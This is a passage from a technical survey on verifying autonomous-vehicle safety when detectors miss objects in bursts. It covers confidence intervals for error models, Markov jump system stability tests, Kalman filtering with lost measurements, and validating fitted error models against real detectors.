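This interval covers only the average detection rate in the bin, so the last step widens it to allow for variation within the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the whole dataset, measure how much it rises or falls across each bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends. In their synthetic study, the true detection probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres, so a bin covering that range needs a margin of 0.24 on each side, however much data it contains. Narrower bins need a smaller margin but contain fewer frames, which widens the Clopper–Pearson interval.

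By the theorem, the true safety probability lies between the combined model's lowest and highest values with the chosen confidence. The theorem requires a conservative model of the car and controller, and it assumes that the logistic curve varies at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this last assumption largely held in their case studies and leave the theory to future work.

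Their braking test, introduced in the discussion of bin widths, ran in the driving simulator CARLA with the detector YOLO11. The error model's data came from slow approaches, which began about 210 metres from the parked car and kept a constant speed of 6 metres per second. In the braking runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and braked lightly, fully or not at all, depending on its distance and speed. It did not brake in frames without a detection. Coming within five metres of the parked car counted as a crash.

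The simulation crashed in 330 of 500 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the true crash probability. Only the full method's range contained this interval at every bin width. The added margin may be larger than necessary, since 70% of it was enough in the synthetic study.

### What the theorem assumes about bursts

The proof assumes that errors in successive frames are independent given the plant state, but the paper doesn't list this among its assumptions. Whenever the car is in a given plant state, the proof uses the same detection probability, whatever the detector reported before. Fog that lasts over several frames violates this assumption.

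For a bursty detector, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the braking car's miss rate, estimated from a very long log, is between 0.09 and 0.11 at every distance. The interval model's highest collision probability is then 0.11¹⁰, or about 3 in 10 billion, while the true probability is 0.0046. The upper end of the interval would have to be 0.58 for the guarantee to hold.

Bursts also make the intervals too narrow, because Clopper–Pearson treats every frame as an independent trial. With the braking car's correlations, 12 frames from a long log give about as much information about the miss rate as one independent frame, so the interval should be about 3.5 times as wide.

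The CARLA test could hardly have exposed either problem. Two thirds of the runs ended in a crash, so a crash probably didn't require a rare, long sequence of misses.

### Confidence sets for hidden states

Adding a hidden condition to the model removes the independence problem, but the counts required for a Clopper–Pearson interval are then unobserved. A perception log records neither the number of degraded frames nor the number of misses among them. Baum–Welch supplies expected counts, but these depend on the fitted parameters. Treating them as observed counts ignores the uncertainty about which frames were degraded and makes the intervals too narrow.

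One replacement is the profile likelihood. To get an interval for r, engineers fix r at a trial value, refit the other parameters and record the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every r for which the refitted log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum. The 1.92 threshold is a large-sample approximation that becomes unreliable when the two error rates are close together. *Computational issues in parameter estimation for hidden Markov models* (2023) leaves profiling out because the method frequently fails to produce an interval.

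The bootstrap refits the model to many artificial datasets and uses the spread of the resulting estimates to measure their uncertainty. In the parametric version, the fitted model generates the data, as in *A Beta-GAM Hidden Markov Model for Proportion Time Series* (2026). This version assumes that the fitted model's structure is correct. Resampling whole drives with replacement avoids that assumption because it preserves the dependence within each drive. It needs a good number of drives, and if none of them had fog, no resampled dataset will either.

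The Bayesian approach starts from a prior distribution over the parameters and updates it with the log. Gibbs sampling, a common algorithm for this, alternates between drawing a plausible sequence of hidden conditions given the current parameters and drawing new parameters using counts from that sequence. If the sequence has 222 degraded frames and 20 of them are followed by a clear one, then under a flat prior the next r is drawn from a Beta(21, 203) distribution. Over many rounds, the draws reflect the uncertainty about both the conditions and the parameters.

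Profile intervals, bootstrap intervals and the standard intervals based on the curvature of the likelihood may be similar when data are plentiful. *A gentle tutorial on accelerated parameter and confidence interval estimation* (2022) compared all three on one dataset, and none was better for every parameter.

It is best to compute the collision probability for each bootstrap fit or posterior draw and then take a percentile. Turning the draws into a separate interval for each parameter loses the dependence between parameters. For example, the two models with identical pair frequencies in the discussion of estimation have collision probabilities of 0.0046 and 0.026. Separate intervals wide enough to include both models also allow the combination p = 0.01, r = 0.09 and e_B = 1, which gives a collision probability of 0.043, higher than either model's.

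### Intervals do not cover the wrong kind of model

All these intervals describe the uncertainty that remains within one class of models, and they shrink as the log grows whether or not that class is right. Suppose degraded periods follow the mixture of short and long outages, but engineers fit a geometric distribution to 900 periods recorded by a visibility sensor. The standard error formula then gives a range for r of about 0.084 to 0.096. Across that range, the fitted model predicts that between 0.6% and 1.2% of periods last longer than 50 frames, but the true figure is 4.7%. A log ten times as long would give a narrower range around the same wrong value.

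Checks on new data can also miss longer error bursts. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* builds an IMDP in one environment, then uses data from another to compute the probability that the new error rates lie inside the IMDP's intervals. In a simulated navigation task, the median of this probability over all plant states was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments. It was zero in ten environments with biased sensor noise, where the success rate had fallen to between 2.5% and 50.5%. But the check counts the detector's outputs in each plant state and ignores their order, so a new town with the same miss rates but much longer bursts would pass.

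Engineers can guard against choosing the wrong model class by computing the result under several classes. Under the three duration distributions considered earlier, the braking car's collision probability is 0.0028, 0.0046 and 0.0062, so a cautious engineer would report 0.0062. This protects only against the alternatives tried, and models with the same miss rate and the same statistics for pairs of misses can still give very different probabilities for long runs of misses.

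### Bounds without a model of correlation

Some bounds hold for any pattern of correlation. Ten misses in a row can't be more likely than a miss in the first frame alone, so the collision probability is at most 0.098. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten for the entire approach reaches this bound. Longer runs give tighter bounds. The probability of five misses in a row is 0.0226, which engineers can estimate from the log without modeling a hidden condition.

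The interval adversary can also provide a guarantee. If the chance of a miss never exceeds 0.8, whatever happened in earlier frames, the collision probability is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. For this bound to hold, the interval must cover the miss rate in the worst condition, not just the average rate.

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, combine two safety margins. Their robot uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, to recognise hazards such as wet-floor signs and lines of traffic cones. They note that a hazard that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect a moment later, so they set aside part of the permitted risk, γ, for situations in which detection fails persistently. For all other situations, they use a deliberately low detection probability m, which depends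 on distance, and take the probability that all k looks at a hazard fail to be (1 − m)^k.

As it moves, the robot must make enough observations to keep a measure of its closeness to undetected hazards below a limit. The theorem then bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe region by the total permitted risk, δ. The bound holds only if m is low enough outside the situations set aside, and the method provides no way to test this.

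Ravichandran and colleagues set δ to 10% and γ to a third of that, and obtained a certificate that 90% of trajectories are safe. In simulation the robot avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 unsafe tasks, or 93%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is 78% to 99%, so the result only weakly supports the certificate. On a real robot, 13 of 15 unsafe tasks succeeded.

Applied to the braking car, these methods give the following bounds:

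| What engineers rely on | Bound on the collision probability |
|---|---|
| The average miss rate | 0.098 |
| The frequency of five misses in a row | 0.0226 |
| A miss rate of at most 0.8 in any frame | 0.107 |
| Setting aside encounters that begin degraded | 0.100 |
| The fitted hidden model, if it is correct | 0.0046 |

Setting risk aside for persistent failures works for a target of 10% if those failures are rarer than that. It can't show that the braking car meets a target of 1 in 1,000, because one encounter in ten begins in the degraded condition. The bound from run frequencies can keep improving as the log grows, because a large enough log contains runs of eight or nine misses. Engineers still need many separate drives to estimate how often such runs occur.

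## Stability analysis with Markov jump linear systems

Control engineers often use a stability test instead of model checking. The test works directly on continuous quantities such as distance and angle, and determines whether errors in the loop die out or grow. For linear systems that switch at random, it requires computing only one number.

### The definition and the test

In a Markov jump linear system, a matrix multiplies the state x, a list of quantities such as position and speed, at every step. A Markov chain determines which matrix applies:

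next x = A_i x, where i is the current mode

The chain moves from mode i to mode j with probability p_ij. For a loop with a detector, one mode might represent a frame with feedback and another a frame without it.

The system is mean-square stable if the average of x xᵀ, which contains the squares and products of the state variables, tends to zero from every starting state and mode. If random noise with constant statistics acts on a stable system, the average settles at a fixed value instead.

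To derive the test, let X_i be the average of x xᵀ with every case outside mode i counted as zero. One step changes these averages to

next X_j = sum over i of p_ij A_i X_i A_iᵀ

Each entry on the left is a fixed weighted sum of entries on the right, so stacking all the entries into one vector turns the step into multiplication by one large matrix, with N n² rows for N modes and n state variables. Repeated multiplication by a matrix shrinks every vector to zero exactly when the matrix's spectral radius, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1.

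Dolgov and Hanebeck (2015), in *Infinite-horizon Linear Optimal Control of Markov Jump Systems without Mode Observation*, give this test together with an equivalent one. The system is mean-square stable if there are positive definite matrices P_i for which

(sum over j of p_ij A_iᵀ P_j A_i) − P_i is negative definite for every i

The condition means that the quantity xᵀP_i x, which acts as an energy, falls on average at every step. (The paper writes the sum over i, but it must be over the next mode, j.) The unknown matrices enter linearly, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which standard software can solve. Engineers like this form because a change of variables often lets them solve for a stabilising controller at the same time.

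### A trailer that the camera sometimes misses

Suppose a car is reversing with a trailer, which swings farther out of line unless the car steers against it. The trailer's angle grows by a factor of 1.2 in each frame where the rear camera misses the trailer, and the steering halves the angle in each frame with a detection. The detector has the same error parameters as the braking car's.

If errors are independent, each frame multiplies the mean square of the angle by

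0.098 × 1.2² + 0.902 × 0.5² = 0.37

This is below 1, so the loop is stable. In the hidden-state model, the factor depends on the condition:

clear: 0.02 × 1.44 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.274

degraded: 0.8 × 1.44 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.202

Multiplying these by the transition probabilities gives the matrix for the test:

| Contribution to \ from | Clear | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 × 0.274 = 0.271 | 0.09 × 1.202 = 0.108 |
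| Degraded | 0.01 × 0.274 = 0.003 | 0.91 × 1.202 = 1.094 |

No entry is negative, so the spectral radius is at least as large as the degraded entry, which exceeds 1. The spectral radius is 1.094, so the loop is unstable and the mean square eventually doubles about every eight frames. The LMI has no solution for the same reason. It requires P_B to be larger than 1.202 × (0.91 P_B + 0.09 P_G), which is more than P_B.

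The observed Markov model, with the same miss rate and frequency of paired misses, has a spectral radius of 0.875, so an engineer who fitted it would conclude that the loop is stable. With the miss rates and the 10% share of degraded frames unchanged, the hidden-state loop is stable only if degraded periods average less than about 5.9 frames.

### Theorems about lost packets

Most of the theory comes from control over unreliable networks, where a lost packet corresponds to a miss. A Kalman filter estimates the state of a linear system from noisy measurements and tracks the size of its error with a covariance matrix. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) studies the case where each measurement arrives independently with probability λ and the filter's input includes whether it arrived.

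Sinopoli and colleagues proved that the average error covariance of an unstable system stays bounded if the probability that a measurement arrives is above a critical value. Otherwise, the average grows without limit from some starting values. The critical probability is at least 1 − 1/α², where α is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of the system matrix. It equals this bound if the system has only one unstable eigenvalue, or if the matrix that maps states to measurements is invertible. For α = 1.25, the bound is 0.36.

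The bound has the same form as the scalar test and requires α²(1 − λ) to be below 1. With α = 1.2, a filter estimating the trailer's angle could tolerate independent misses in up to 69% of frames. For other systems, Sinopoli and colleagues gave only upper and lower bounds on the threshold. Park and Sahai later characterised it completely in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*.

Smith and Seiler (2002), in *Estimation with lossy measurements*, modeled packet losses as a two-state Markov chain. Instead of recalculating the correction at every step as the Kalman filter does, their estimator chooses from a set of precomputed corrections according to which of the last few packets arrived. They proved that a stable estimator of this kind exists if and only if a certain iteration converges, and that the iteration then yields the best corrections. In their example, the mean squared error was 2.205 when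 the choice depended on only the last packet, 2.096 with the last two and 2.049 with the last six, so most of the benefit came from the most recent few. They expected the transition probabilities to vary for moving vehicles, but left open how sensitive the design is to errors in them.

Seiler and Sengupta (2005) moved from estimation to control in *An H∞ approach to networked control*. The H∞ norm measures how strongly a control loop amplifies disturbances in the worst case. They gave a necessary and sufficient matrix inequality condition for computing this norm under random packet loss, and necessary and sufficient linear matrix inequality (LMI) conditions for designing the best controller. They then applied the results to vehicle control.

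Huang and Dey (2007) returned to the Kalman filter with Markovian losses. They studied the peak covariance, the expected error at the moment when the channel recovers from an outage. According to Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, Huang and Dey proved a sufficient condition for it to stay bounded in general and a necessary and sufficient one for systems with a single state variable. If one measurement is enough to determine the whole state, the condition is

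α²(1 − q) < 1

where q is the probability that a packet arrives after a loss. The probability that an outage begins does not appear. For stability in such systems, it matters how long outages last, but not how often they start.

The frequency of outages can matter in other systems. Wu and colleagues proved that a critical curve separates the stable combinations of failure and recovery probabilities from the unstable ones. One of their examples also shows how conservative a sufficient condition can be. With eigenvalues of 1.2 and 1.3 and q = 0.65, Huang and Dey's condition guaranteed a bounded peak covariance only for failure probabilities below 0.04. A simple formula from Wu and colleagues raised that limit to 0.22, and their LMI raised it to almost 1.

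Applying these results to detectors requires care. The "Gilbert–Elliott" channel in the title of Wu and colleagues' paper is an observed Markov model. For the trailer, that model gives α²(1 − q) = 1.44 × 0.601 = 0.865, which passes the test. If the detector missed every frame of a degraded period, the figure would be 1.44 × 0.91 = 1.31, which fails. The filters also need information about which packets were lost, but a detector doesn't indicate when it has missed an object.

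### Car following with missed detections

*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies jump systems to AI perception. In its example, one car follows another at a set distance. The controller receives the errors in distance and speed in the detection mode, but only the speed error in the miss mode. Both measurements also contain random noise and a constant bias.

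Their first theorem applies the LMI above to the closed loop. If suitable P_i exist, the mean-square error eventually stays below a fixed bound despite the noise and bias. Further theorems use the inequality to design the controller, either for stability alone or for the lowest guaranteed cost, which combines tracking error and control effort.

The simulation uses steps of 0.01 seconds and these transition probabilities:

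| From \ to | Miss | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Detection | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In 200 trials by Yan and colleagues, the controller with the best guaranteed cost quickly reached a small error. The controller designed only for stability avoided collisions, but it converged much more slowly and its commands fluctuated wildly. Its published gains imply that it removes only about 0.3% of the distance error per second, so a provably stable loop can still perform poorly. A third controller, the widely used intelligent driver model, did not converge, and some of its runs entered the collision zone.

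Yan and colleagues chose the transition matrix rather than fitting it to a detector. It produces misses in 40% of steps, but a run of misses lasts only 3.3 steps on average, or 33 milliseconds. The probability that a run lasts a second is below 1 in 10¹⁵. The trials therefore test frequent, very short gaps, whereas the braking car's degraded periods average 1.1 seconds.

A companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), treats the same problem in continuous time. Runs of missed detections last a quarter of a second on average and take up 11% of the time in two scenarios and 43% in a third. In the third scenario, where the leading car also kept changing speed, only the proposed controller stabilised the loop. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume known transition rates, which may vary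 with weather, traffic and light.

The model also makes a miss fairly harmless, because the controller still receives the speed error. A real detector that misses a car usually provides no speed for it either. During a miss, the best controller in the first paper uses the speed error to match the other car's speed, so the distance error stops changing. With its published gains and no noise or bias, the loop is mean-square stable for any transition probabilities under which miss runs eventually end, because one energy function never rises during a miss and falls by at least 0.6% at every detection. The stability result places no limit on the length of a miss run.

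### Controllers that do not know the mode

Both papers by Yan and colleagues use one set of gains for detections and another for misses, so the controller has to know which mode it is in. It can plausibly know this for a car it is already tracking, but not for an object the detector has not yet reported.

In the first paper's example, stability does not depend on this knowledge. Using the detection gains at every step would also keep the loop stable, because the model represents a miss as a distance error of zero, plus noise and bias. But after a real miss, an ordinary cruise control speeds up to its set speed, as it would on an empty road. A more realistic miss mode would include that acceleration.

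Control theory has several methods for modes that are hidden or only partly observed. Dolgov and Hanebeck use one constant gain for all modes. The optimal controller would be nonlinear, because its commands also affect the information available about the mode, and it is intractable to compute. In their simulations of a two-mode system, the constant gain had a control cost between 0.3% and 15% higher than the optimal controller with access to the mode. Their algorithm can converge to a gain that does not stabilise the system, so they recommend checking each result with the spectral-radius test.

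*State feedback control of Markov jump linear systems with hidden-Markov mode observation* (2015) covers controllers that observe the mode only at random times set by a second Markov chain. When the controller's information is added to the chain, the closed loop becomes an ordinary Markov jump linear system, so the usual stability test applies. A detector model can do the same by including the hidden condition, the latest output and the controller's memory in the mode.

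The closest match to a silent miss is in *Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Lumpable Cluster Observations* (Persiani, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system with three modes: normal operation, an undetected fault and a detected fault. The controller cannot tell the first two apart and sees only "apparently normal" or "apparent fault". The probability of a detected fault at the next step depends on which of the two apparently normal modes holds, so it is uncertain too. Persiani and colleagues design for the worst case, with one gain for each group of modes that look alike, and give conditions under which the closed loop is stable.

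These designs only partly answer the objection about unknown modes, because all three assume that the controller can measure the state x even when it cannot observe the mode. A missed detection removes information about x, so the controller also needs an estimator that works without knowing which frames were misses.

### Stability and the probability of a collision

A loop can be mean-square unstable and still very unlikely to fail. After 100 frames, the mean square of the trailer's angle is more than 900 times its starting value, but about 90% of that mean comes from the roughly 1 in 110,000 runs in which every frame is degraded. In a typical run, the angle shrinks almost to zero, and it converges to zero with probability 1. If the trailer starts at 1% of the angle at which it jackknifes, its probability of ever jackknifing is below 1 in 3,500. The mean square gives enormous weight to angles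 far beyond the jackknife point, although for safety they all count as the same failure.

A stable loop can also be dangerous, because stability describes long-run behavior and a collision may happen before then. With independent errors, the trailer loop is stable, with a mean-square factor of 0.37. But if the trailer starts at 90% of the jackknife angle, a single miss in the first frame is enough to make it jackknife, so the failure probability is 9.8%.

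The two measures also respond to different parameters. If degraded periods start half as often, with p at 0.005 instead of 0.01, the braking car's collision probability falls from 0.0046 to 0.0024, but the trailer's spectral radius remains 1.094. The distribution of dwell times has the opposite effect. All the models below have the same miss rate, and the three hidden-state models also have the same average degraded period:

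| Error model | Trailer: spectral radius | Braking car: collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.37 (stable) | 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Observed Markov | 0.88 (stable) | 0.0010 |
| Hidden, chain of four sub-states | 0.88 (stable) | 0.0028 |
| Hidden, geometric | 1.09 (unstable) | 0.0046 |
| Hidden, short and long mixture | 1.18 (unstable) | 0.0062 |

Replacing the four-state chain with a geometric dwell-time distribution makes the trailer mean-square unstable but raises the braking car's risk by only a factor of 1.6. Mean-square stability depends on the tail of the dwell-time distribution, where logs contain the least data.

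A bound on the mean square gives some information about safety. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an error exceeds L at a given moment is at most its mean square divided by L². If a following car's root-mean-square distance error is 1 metre and its set distance is 5 metres, the probability that it has closed the gap is at most 4% at any one moment. But summing this over 100 frames bounds the probability that it closes the gap in any of them by 400%, which is useless. The companion paper by Yan and colleagues derives a mean-square bound that holds at every moment, but it has the same limitation. Other researchers study probabilities directly, as Epstein, Shi and colleagues (2008) did for estimation in *Probabilistic performance of state estimation across a lossy network*.

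The standard test also assumes that the state does not influence the mode. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Adaptive Stabilizability of Continuous-Time Markov Jump Linear Stochastic Systems* (2026), for example, requires an exogenous chain, one that runs independently of the system it affects. If the transition probabilities change only with the weather, a stricter test can be used. *Linear quadratic regulation of polytopic time-inhomogeneous Markov jump linear systems* (2019) lets these probabilities vary within known limits and replaces the spectral radius with a joint spectral radius, which covers every order in which the matrices may occur.

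A trailer at a wide angle may leave the camera's view, so a large error makes further misses more likely. Thapliyal's *Kalman Filtering for LTI Systems with State Dependent Packet Losses* develops an estimator for such losses. If the closed loop has a definite failure limit, engineers can instead use a product model that divides the angle into bins.

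## Testing a fitted model on held-out logs and in simulation

Model checking and stability tests analyze the fitted error model, so engineers also need to test how well that model matches the real detector. They can compare it with logs held out from fitting. They can also run the same controller with the error model and with the real detector, and compare how the car behaves.

### Holding out whole drives

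Shuffling all the frames and holding out 20% of them, a common method, leaks information from the training set into the test set when a detector's errors come in bursts. With the braking car's parameters, 91% of degraded frames would belong to a degraded period that has frames in both sets, so the test set would contain hardly any new degraded periods. A held-out frame between two misses is itself a miss with probability 0.79, compared with 0.098 for a frame chosen at random. A flexible model can therefore score well by copying neighbouring frames.

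The leak can also reverse the ranking of two models. Take the earlier log with a sunny drive (2% misses) and a rainy one (17.6%). One model uses the pooled miss rate and the other memorises a rate for each drive. The table gives the average natural log-likelihood per held-out frame, where higher is better:

| | Pooled rate | Memorised rates |
|---|---|---|
| Frames shuffled | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| New drives, half of them rainy | −0.32 | −0.37 |

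In the second row, the memorising model has no rate for a new drive and picks one of the two old ones at random.

Engineers should assign each drive entirely to the training set or the test set. If several drives pass the same tunnel or row of parked vans, engineers should also split the data by location, especially if the car will be used in other towns. If they have few drives, they can hold out each one in turn, fit the model to the rest, and average the scores on the held-out drives. They also need to choose the matching threshold and the number of hidden states without using the test drives.

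### Five tests and their blind spots

The first test is the held-out log-likelihood, which the forward algorithm computes. It has no natural pass mark, so it is mainly useful for comparing models, drive by drive. The second compares the correlation between misses at each distance in frames. The third uses the survival curve of miss runs, which gives the share of runs that last at least k frames. The fourth looks at the gaps between runs, counted in detections. The table shows what the two burst models predict for the braking car:

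| Statistic | Observed Markov | Hidden | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood per frame | −0.23 | −0.20 | Rare, very long runs |
| Correlation ten frames apart | 0.003 | 0.22 | Patterns involving three or more frames |
| Runs of ten or more misses | 1.0% | 3.2% | How the runs are spaced |
| Gaps of a single detection | 4% | 29% | The order of runs and gaps |

The average gap between miss runs is 23 detections in both models, but the hidden-state model has many more short gaps because a detection in a degraded period often separates two miss runs. These short gaps matter for a tracker that needs several detections close together.

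Survival curves need a correction because tracks cut off the longest runs. In the 20-second nuScenes scenes that Piazzoni and colleagues used, no recorded run can be longer than about 40 labelled frames. The Kaplan–Meier estimator corrects for this by computing, for each length, the share of runs still under observation that continued. It does not cover runs already under way when a track begins, which cause the braking car's collisions. For those runs, engineers can count the pedestrians that the detector missed in all of their first k frames.

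The fifth test compares simulated logs with the real one. Engineers use the fitted model to generate, say, 1,000 logs with the same track lengths and unlabelled frames as the held-out log. They compute a statistic for each simulated log and check whether the real value falls within the middle 95% of the simulated values. This works for any statistic, including the longest miss run, and track ends and unlabelled frames cut runs short in the simulated logs just as they do in the real one. But the test can reveal only faults that affect the chosen statistics, and almost any model passes on a short log. For example, a log with 20 degraded periods should contain about three runs of ten or more misses under the hidden model and one under the observed Markov model, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two models.

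### A model that passes on average and fails in the tail

Suppose the braking-car model is correct for 998 pedestrians in 1,000, but the detector never reports the other two, perhaps because they are carrying large boxes. A training log with 281 tracks has a 57% chance of containing no such pedestrian. Engineers who fit the model to such a log and then test it on 1,000 new tracks of 30 frames each would be comparing these figures:

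| | Fitted model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Missed in the first 10 frames (collision) | 0.0046 | 0.0066 |
| Missed in the first 20 frames | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |
| Missed in all 30 frames | 0.000008 | 0.0020 |

The model passes the miss-rate test because the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.005. It also passes the likelihood test, because its expected score is only 0.0003 per frame below the true model's, a hundredth of the difference between the two burst models above. But it understates the probability of 30 misses in a row by a factor of about 250.

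Engineers can find the fault in simulated logs by counting the pedestrians who were never detected. Fewer than 1 in 100 simulated logs contain one, while the real test log contains at least one with probability 0.86. Packet radio has the same problem. In one example from *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models*, the probability of ten consecutive losses within 60 slots ranged from 0.1% to 29% across channels with the same loss rate and mean burst length.

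### Why two diagnostics from fading channels can disagree

Krishnamachari and Gutierrez use two measures to test the observed Markov model they derive from a fading radio signal. The Markov gap is the largest change in the probability of the next outcome from conditioning on the last two outcomes instead of only the last one. It is zero if the observed Markov model is exact. The run-length distance is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all lengths) between the true distribution of run lengths and the model's geometric one.

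They compared a signal that varies smoothly with one that fluctuates roughly, with the failure threshold at the signal's average. The correlation length sets how slowly the signal changes, measured here in time slots:

| Signal | Correlation length | Markov gap | Run-length distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 2 slots | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| Smooth | 15 slots | 0.029 | 0.183 |
| Rough | 2 slots | 0.057 | 0.072 |
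| Rough | 15 slots | 0.185 | 0.255 |

For the smooth signal, a run is most likely to end soon after it begins, while the signal is still near the threshold. As the signal changes more slowly, the measures move in opposite directions because the error at each step shrinks, but the runs get longer and the errors accumulate. For example, if a run continues with probability 0.95 per frame and a model uses 0.93, the error is only 0.02 per frame, but the model underestimates the probability of a run longer than 50 frames by a factor of almost three.

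A large Markov gap can also be easier to reduce than a small one. At a correlation length of eight slots, giving the model one more slot of memory cut the run-length distance from 0.204 to 0.088 for the rough signal, but only from 0.167 to 0.137 for the smooth one. The rough signal's future depends only on its present value, so most of the missing memory is one step back, while the smooth signal has a longer memory.

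When the braking car's hidden model is the true model, both measures show that the observed Markov model is wrong, with a gap of 0.25 and a run-length distance of 0.22. But the run-length distance weights each difference by how common it is, so the pedestrians who are never detected would change it by less than 0.002. For safety, it is better to plot both survival curves on a logarithmic scale and compare their ratio at the run lengths that cause failures.

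### Comparing the error model with the real detector in closed loop

Statistical tests do not show which errors matter to the controller. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that an error model is valid if and only if the vehicle behaves comparably with the model and with the perception system it replaces. Engineers can test this directly in a simulator by running the controller once with the real detector processing rendered images or laser scans, and once with the error model receiving the true scene. They keep the scenarios, controller and vehicle dynamics the same, then compare failure rates and trajectories.

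Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, ran an early test of this kind in CARLA. Their error model is a neural network that takes each object's position, speed, size and degree of occlusion, and draws a detection or a miss and a position error. In the first task, the car follows another vehicle that suddenly changes lane and reveals a parked car. They compared the network with three simpler replacements for the laser-scan detector PIXOR:

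| Input to the controller | Time of hardest braking | Mean distance from the detector's trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 13.5 s | 0 |
| Neural error model | 13.5 s | 0.4 m |
| Misses only (logistic regression) | 15.8 s | 1.6 m |
| Position errors only | 19.0 s | 4.9 m |
| True positions | 19.9 s | 4.9 m |

Misses delayed braking in this task, so the model with only position errors behaved almost like perfect perception.

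The second task used the much more varied routes of the CARLA leaderboard, a public driving benchmark, and the detector CenterPoint:

| | Real detector | Neural error model | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The error model is clearly closer to the detector than true positions are, but the collision counts of 60 and 63 make the agreement look tighter than it is. If collisions are independent, those counts are compatible with a true ratio between 0.74 and 1.5. The median time between collisions is also 50% longer with the error model. The model produces no false positives, while the real detector sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner. The model also draws each miss independently given its inputs,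 so it cannot reproduce bursts caused by anything else. Sadeghi and colleagues split their data by scenario, training on scenarios 0 to 58 and testing on 59 to 62. But these scenarios also came from the leaderboard, so the closed-loop routes probably overlapped with the training data.

A later test replaces the car's controller with traffic software. In *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, Zhu and Feng (2025) predict CenterPoint's misses from the positions and sizes of surrounding vehicles, then reconstruct the paths of all vehicles on a simulated highway from what a few automated cars detect. The mean position error was 1.525 metres with the real detector, 1.522 with their model and 1.306 with perfect detection. They found no significant difference between the model and the detector over 39 planning periods, but this doesn't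 prove that the two are equivalent. To test equivalence, engineers should decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

Two models can also have similar failure rates but fail in different situations. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests a fast substitute for a driving planner on 5,119 recorded situations. The planner's path led to a collision in 1.60% of them and the substitute's in 1.52%, but the planner collided in only 60% of the situations where the substitute did. A random error model should have failure rates similar to the detector's within each type of scenario, such as night, rain or a partly hidden pedestrian, though it can't be expected to fail in exactly the same runs.

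### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose engineers want to distinguish two small failure probabilities, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of finding the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

| Failure probabilities | What differs | Runs of each version |
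|---|---|---|
| 0.0046 and 0.026 | Two hidden models with the same pair frequencies | 520 |
| 0.0046 and 0.0010 | Hidden and observed Markov models | 3,400 |
| 0.0046 and 0.0066 | Without and with pedestrians who are never detected | 22,000 |
| 0.0046 and 0.0062 | Geometric outages and the short-and-long mixture | 33,000 |
| 1 and 2 in a million | A doubling of a very small risk | 24 million |

Closed-loop tests with real detectors are usually much smaller. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) studies braking behaviour by running a camera detector on 155 simulated routes with three random seeds each, for a total of 465 runs. The braking car would collide about twice on average in that many runs.

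Most of the computing time goes to the detector. On a laptop processor, Sadeghi and colleagues needed 1.64 seconds per frame with the real detector, which took 1.51 seconds of that. They needed only 0.09 seconds per frame with the error model. At 1.64 seconds per frame, 24 million ten-frame approaches would take about 12 years.

Two measures reduce the number of test runs. A model checker can compute the error model's failure probability exactly, so only the real detector needs test runs. Telling a true probability of 0.0046 from a predicted 0.0010 then takes about 1,500 runs. Engineers can also create the dangerous condition on purpose, for example by placing the sun low in every run. If this raises both probabilities tenfold, to 0.046 and 0.010, about 340 runs of each version are enough. They must then establish separately how often the sun is low.

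### Models fitted to real roads

Sadeghi and colleagues could compare the two versions fairly because they trained their error model on simulated data. A model fitted to real road data doesn't allow the same comparison, because if the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the log contains no images from its new position. Piazzoni and colleagues call for physical tests, which would also have to check the simulator's vehicle dynamics. They suggest comparing the size and distribution of the errors as an easier but arguably less effective alternative.

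The braking car is a favourable case for testing on recorded images, because its controller does nothing until the first report. The images therefore remain valid up to that report, whose timing decides whether the car collides. But human drivers usually slow down for a pedestrian, so few logs show an approach at a constant 14 metres per second. A test track with a dummy can supply such approaches, though even 300 of them without a collision would show only, with 95% confidence, that the collision probability is below 1%.

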